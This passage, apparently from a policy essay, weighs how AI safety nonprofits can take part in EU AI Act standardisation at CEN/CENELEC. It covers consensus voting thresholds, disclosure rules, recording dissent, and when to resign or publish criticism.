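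The outcome Holtman describes is likely when the Act clearly requires something, the draft already contains the requirement, and industry experts also accept that no method works. A weaker standard is more likely when the experts disagree about whether a method is good enough, or when they can require a procedure instead of a result. Most disputes about catastrophic risk are of this kind. For example, the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not mention loss of human control, so the Commission would have little reason to reject a standard that left it out.

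Deadlines also favour weaker text. Hallensleben complained in his slides that some stakeholders put their own interests above the need to compromise and reach a timely consensus. He may have meant companies, but a chair under pressure could easily think the same of a safety researcher who keeps objecting. The committee set aside contributions to the risk catalogue simply because they were late.

If the researcher keeps objecting, the others can go ahead anyway, because consensus does not require unanimity. Under CEN's rules, objectors can block a draft in the formal vote only if they have more than 45% of the votes or the support of countries with more than 35% of the voting countries' population. A few nonprofit staff in national delegations fall far short of either threshold unless a large country's committee agrees with them.

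Provoking a deletion may still be worthwhile if the European Commission would write the missing text. Yeung and Shaw would prefer the Commission to write the contested parts, and a safety researcher might get a stronger text that way. But the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications for the AI Act and would reconsider only if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory.

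### Conditions for joining and leaving

A safety nonprofit can reduce the risk of endorsing a weak standard by deciding in advance what it will disclose and when it will withdraw. The table shows how far the CEN and CENELEC rules allow this.

| Condition | What the rules permit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Publish its own proposals | Experts may keep using their own contributions, if this does not harm the use of the common work | It may not publish the working draft that a proposal would change |
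| Publish comments at enquiry | Anyone can comment on the enquiry draft and explain the comments publicly | The structure of the text is already settled |
| Record dissent | The record must show who still objected if members decide by majority | The public cannot read the minutes |
| Say who opposed a proposal | Only with that person's consent, unless the official minutes contain the information | Readers cannot learn which interests prevailed |
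| Announce criteria for leaving | Nothing prevents this before the nonprofit joins, when it has no confidential information | Outsiders must be able to check whether the criteria are met |
| Explain a resignation | It may criticise any published draft or standard | It may not describe working drafts or continuing discussions |

The right to reuse contributions is more useful than it looks. A nonprofit could publish a clause on testing for dangerous capabilities on its own website, then submit it to the working group. Anyone could compare the clause with the enquiry draft when it appears, which would partly solve the problem of proving influence and cost almost nothing. The AI Standards Lab's public catalogue of risks already works somewhat like this, although the Lab wrote it for any committee to use. The nonprofit should publish first if it can, because the condition about not harming the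 common work is vague and somebody may object later.

Publishing a clause has a tactical disadvantage. Colleagues may find it harder to accept a proposal if doing so looks like a public victory for one group, and a nonprofit that has announced its minimum demands has less room to compromise. It could publish the few clauses it cares about most and negotiate privately over the rest.

Recording a formal objection can influence the chair and national bodies, and it would help a researcher who later had to show that they had not approved a clause. But it does not correct a public impression that everybody agreed. A short public statement at the enquiry stage would do more to correct that impression. Without revealing anything from a meeting, the nonprofit could say that it took part, that it considers the published draft inadequate in two named places, and that its participation is not an endorsement.

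NIST's rules are stricter in this respect. Consortium members may describe the consortium publicly only in words NIST has approved. A nonprofit that insists on being free to criticise should therefore settle this before signing the agreement, or stay outside the consortium and comment on NIST's drafts.

Criteria for leaving a committee work best when they concern a public text. A journalist or funder could check a criterion such as "We will leave if the enquiry draft lets a provider approve its own risk criteria without independent review." A criterion such as "We will leave if the committee stops listening to us" is easy to reinterpret after two years of meetings, when the people involved have made friends there and would lose a title by leaving.

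The enquiry is also the best time to resign. A nonprofit that resigns earlier cannot explain which clause it objects to, because the draft is still confidential, and one that waits until publication has missed the last real opportunity to influence the national bodies. If it resigns during the enquiry and publishes a detailed explanation, the national bodies can read it while they are deciding how to vote. But somebody in Gealy's position would give up a lot by resigning then, since the project leader helps decide how the group answers the enquiry comments. It would make more sense for him to stay through that work while colleagues outside the committee published the criticism.

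A nonprofit that leaves after the Commission has cited a standard can still challenge it formally, but only through an EU government or the European Parliament. Either can object that the standard does not fully meet the law's requirements, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Having helped draft the standard, the nonprofit can show a government where the published text falls short.
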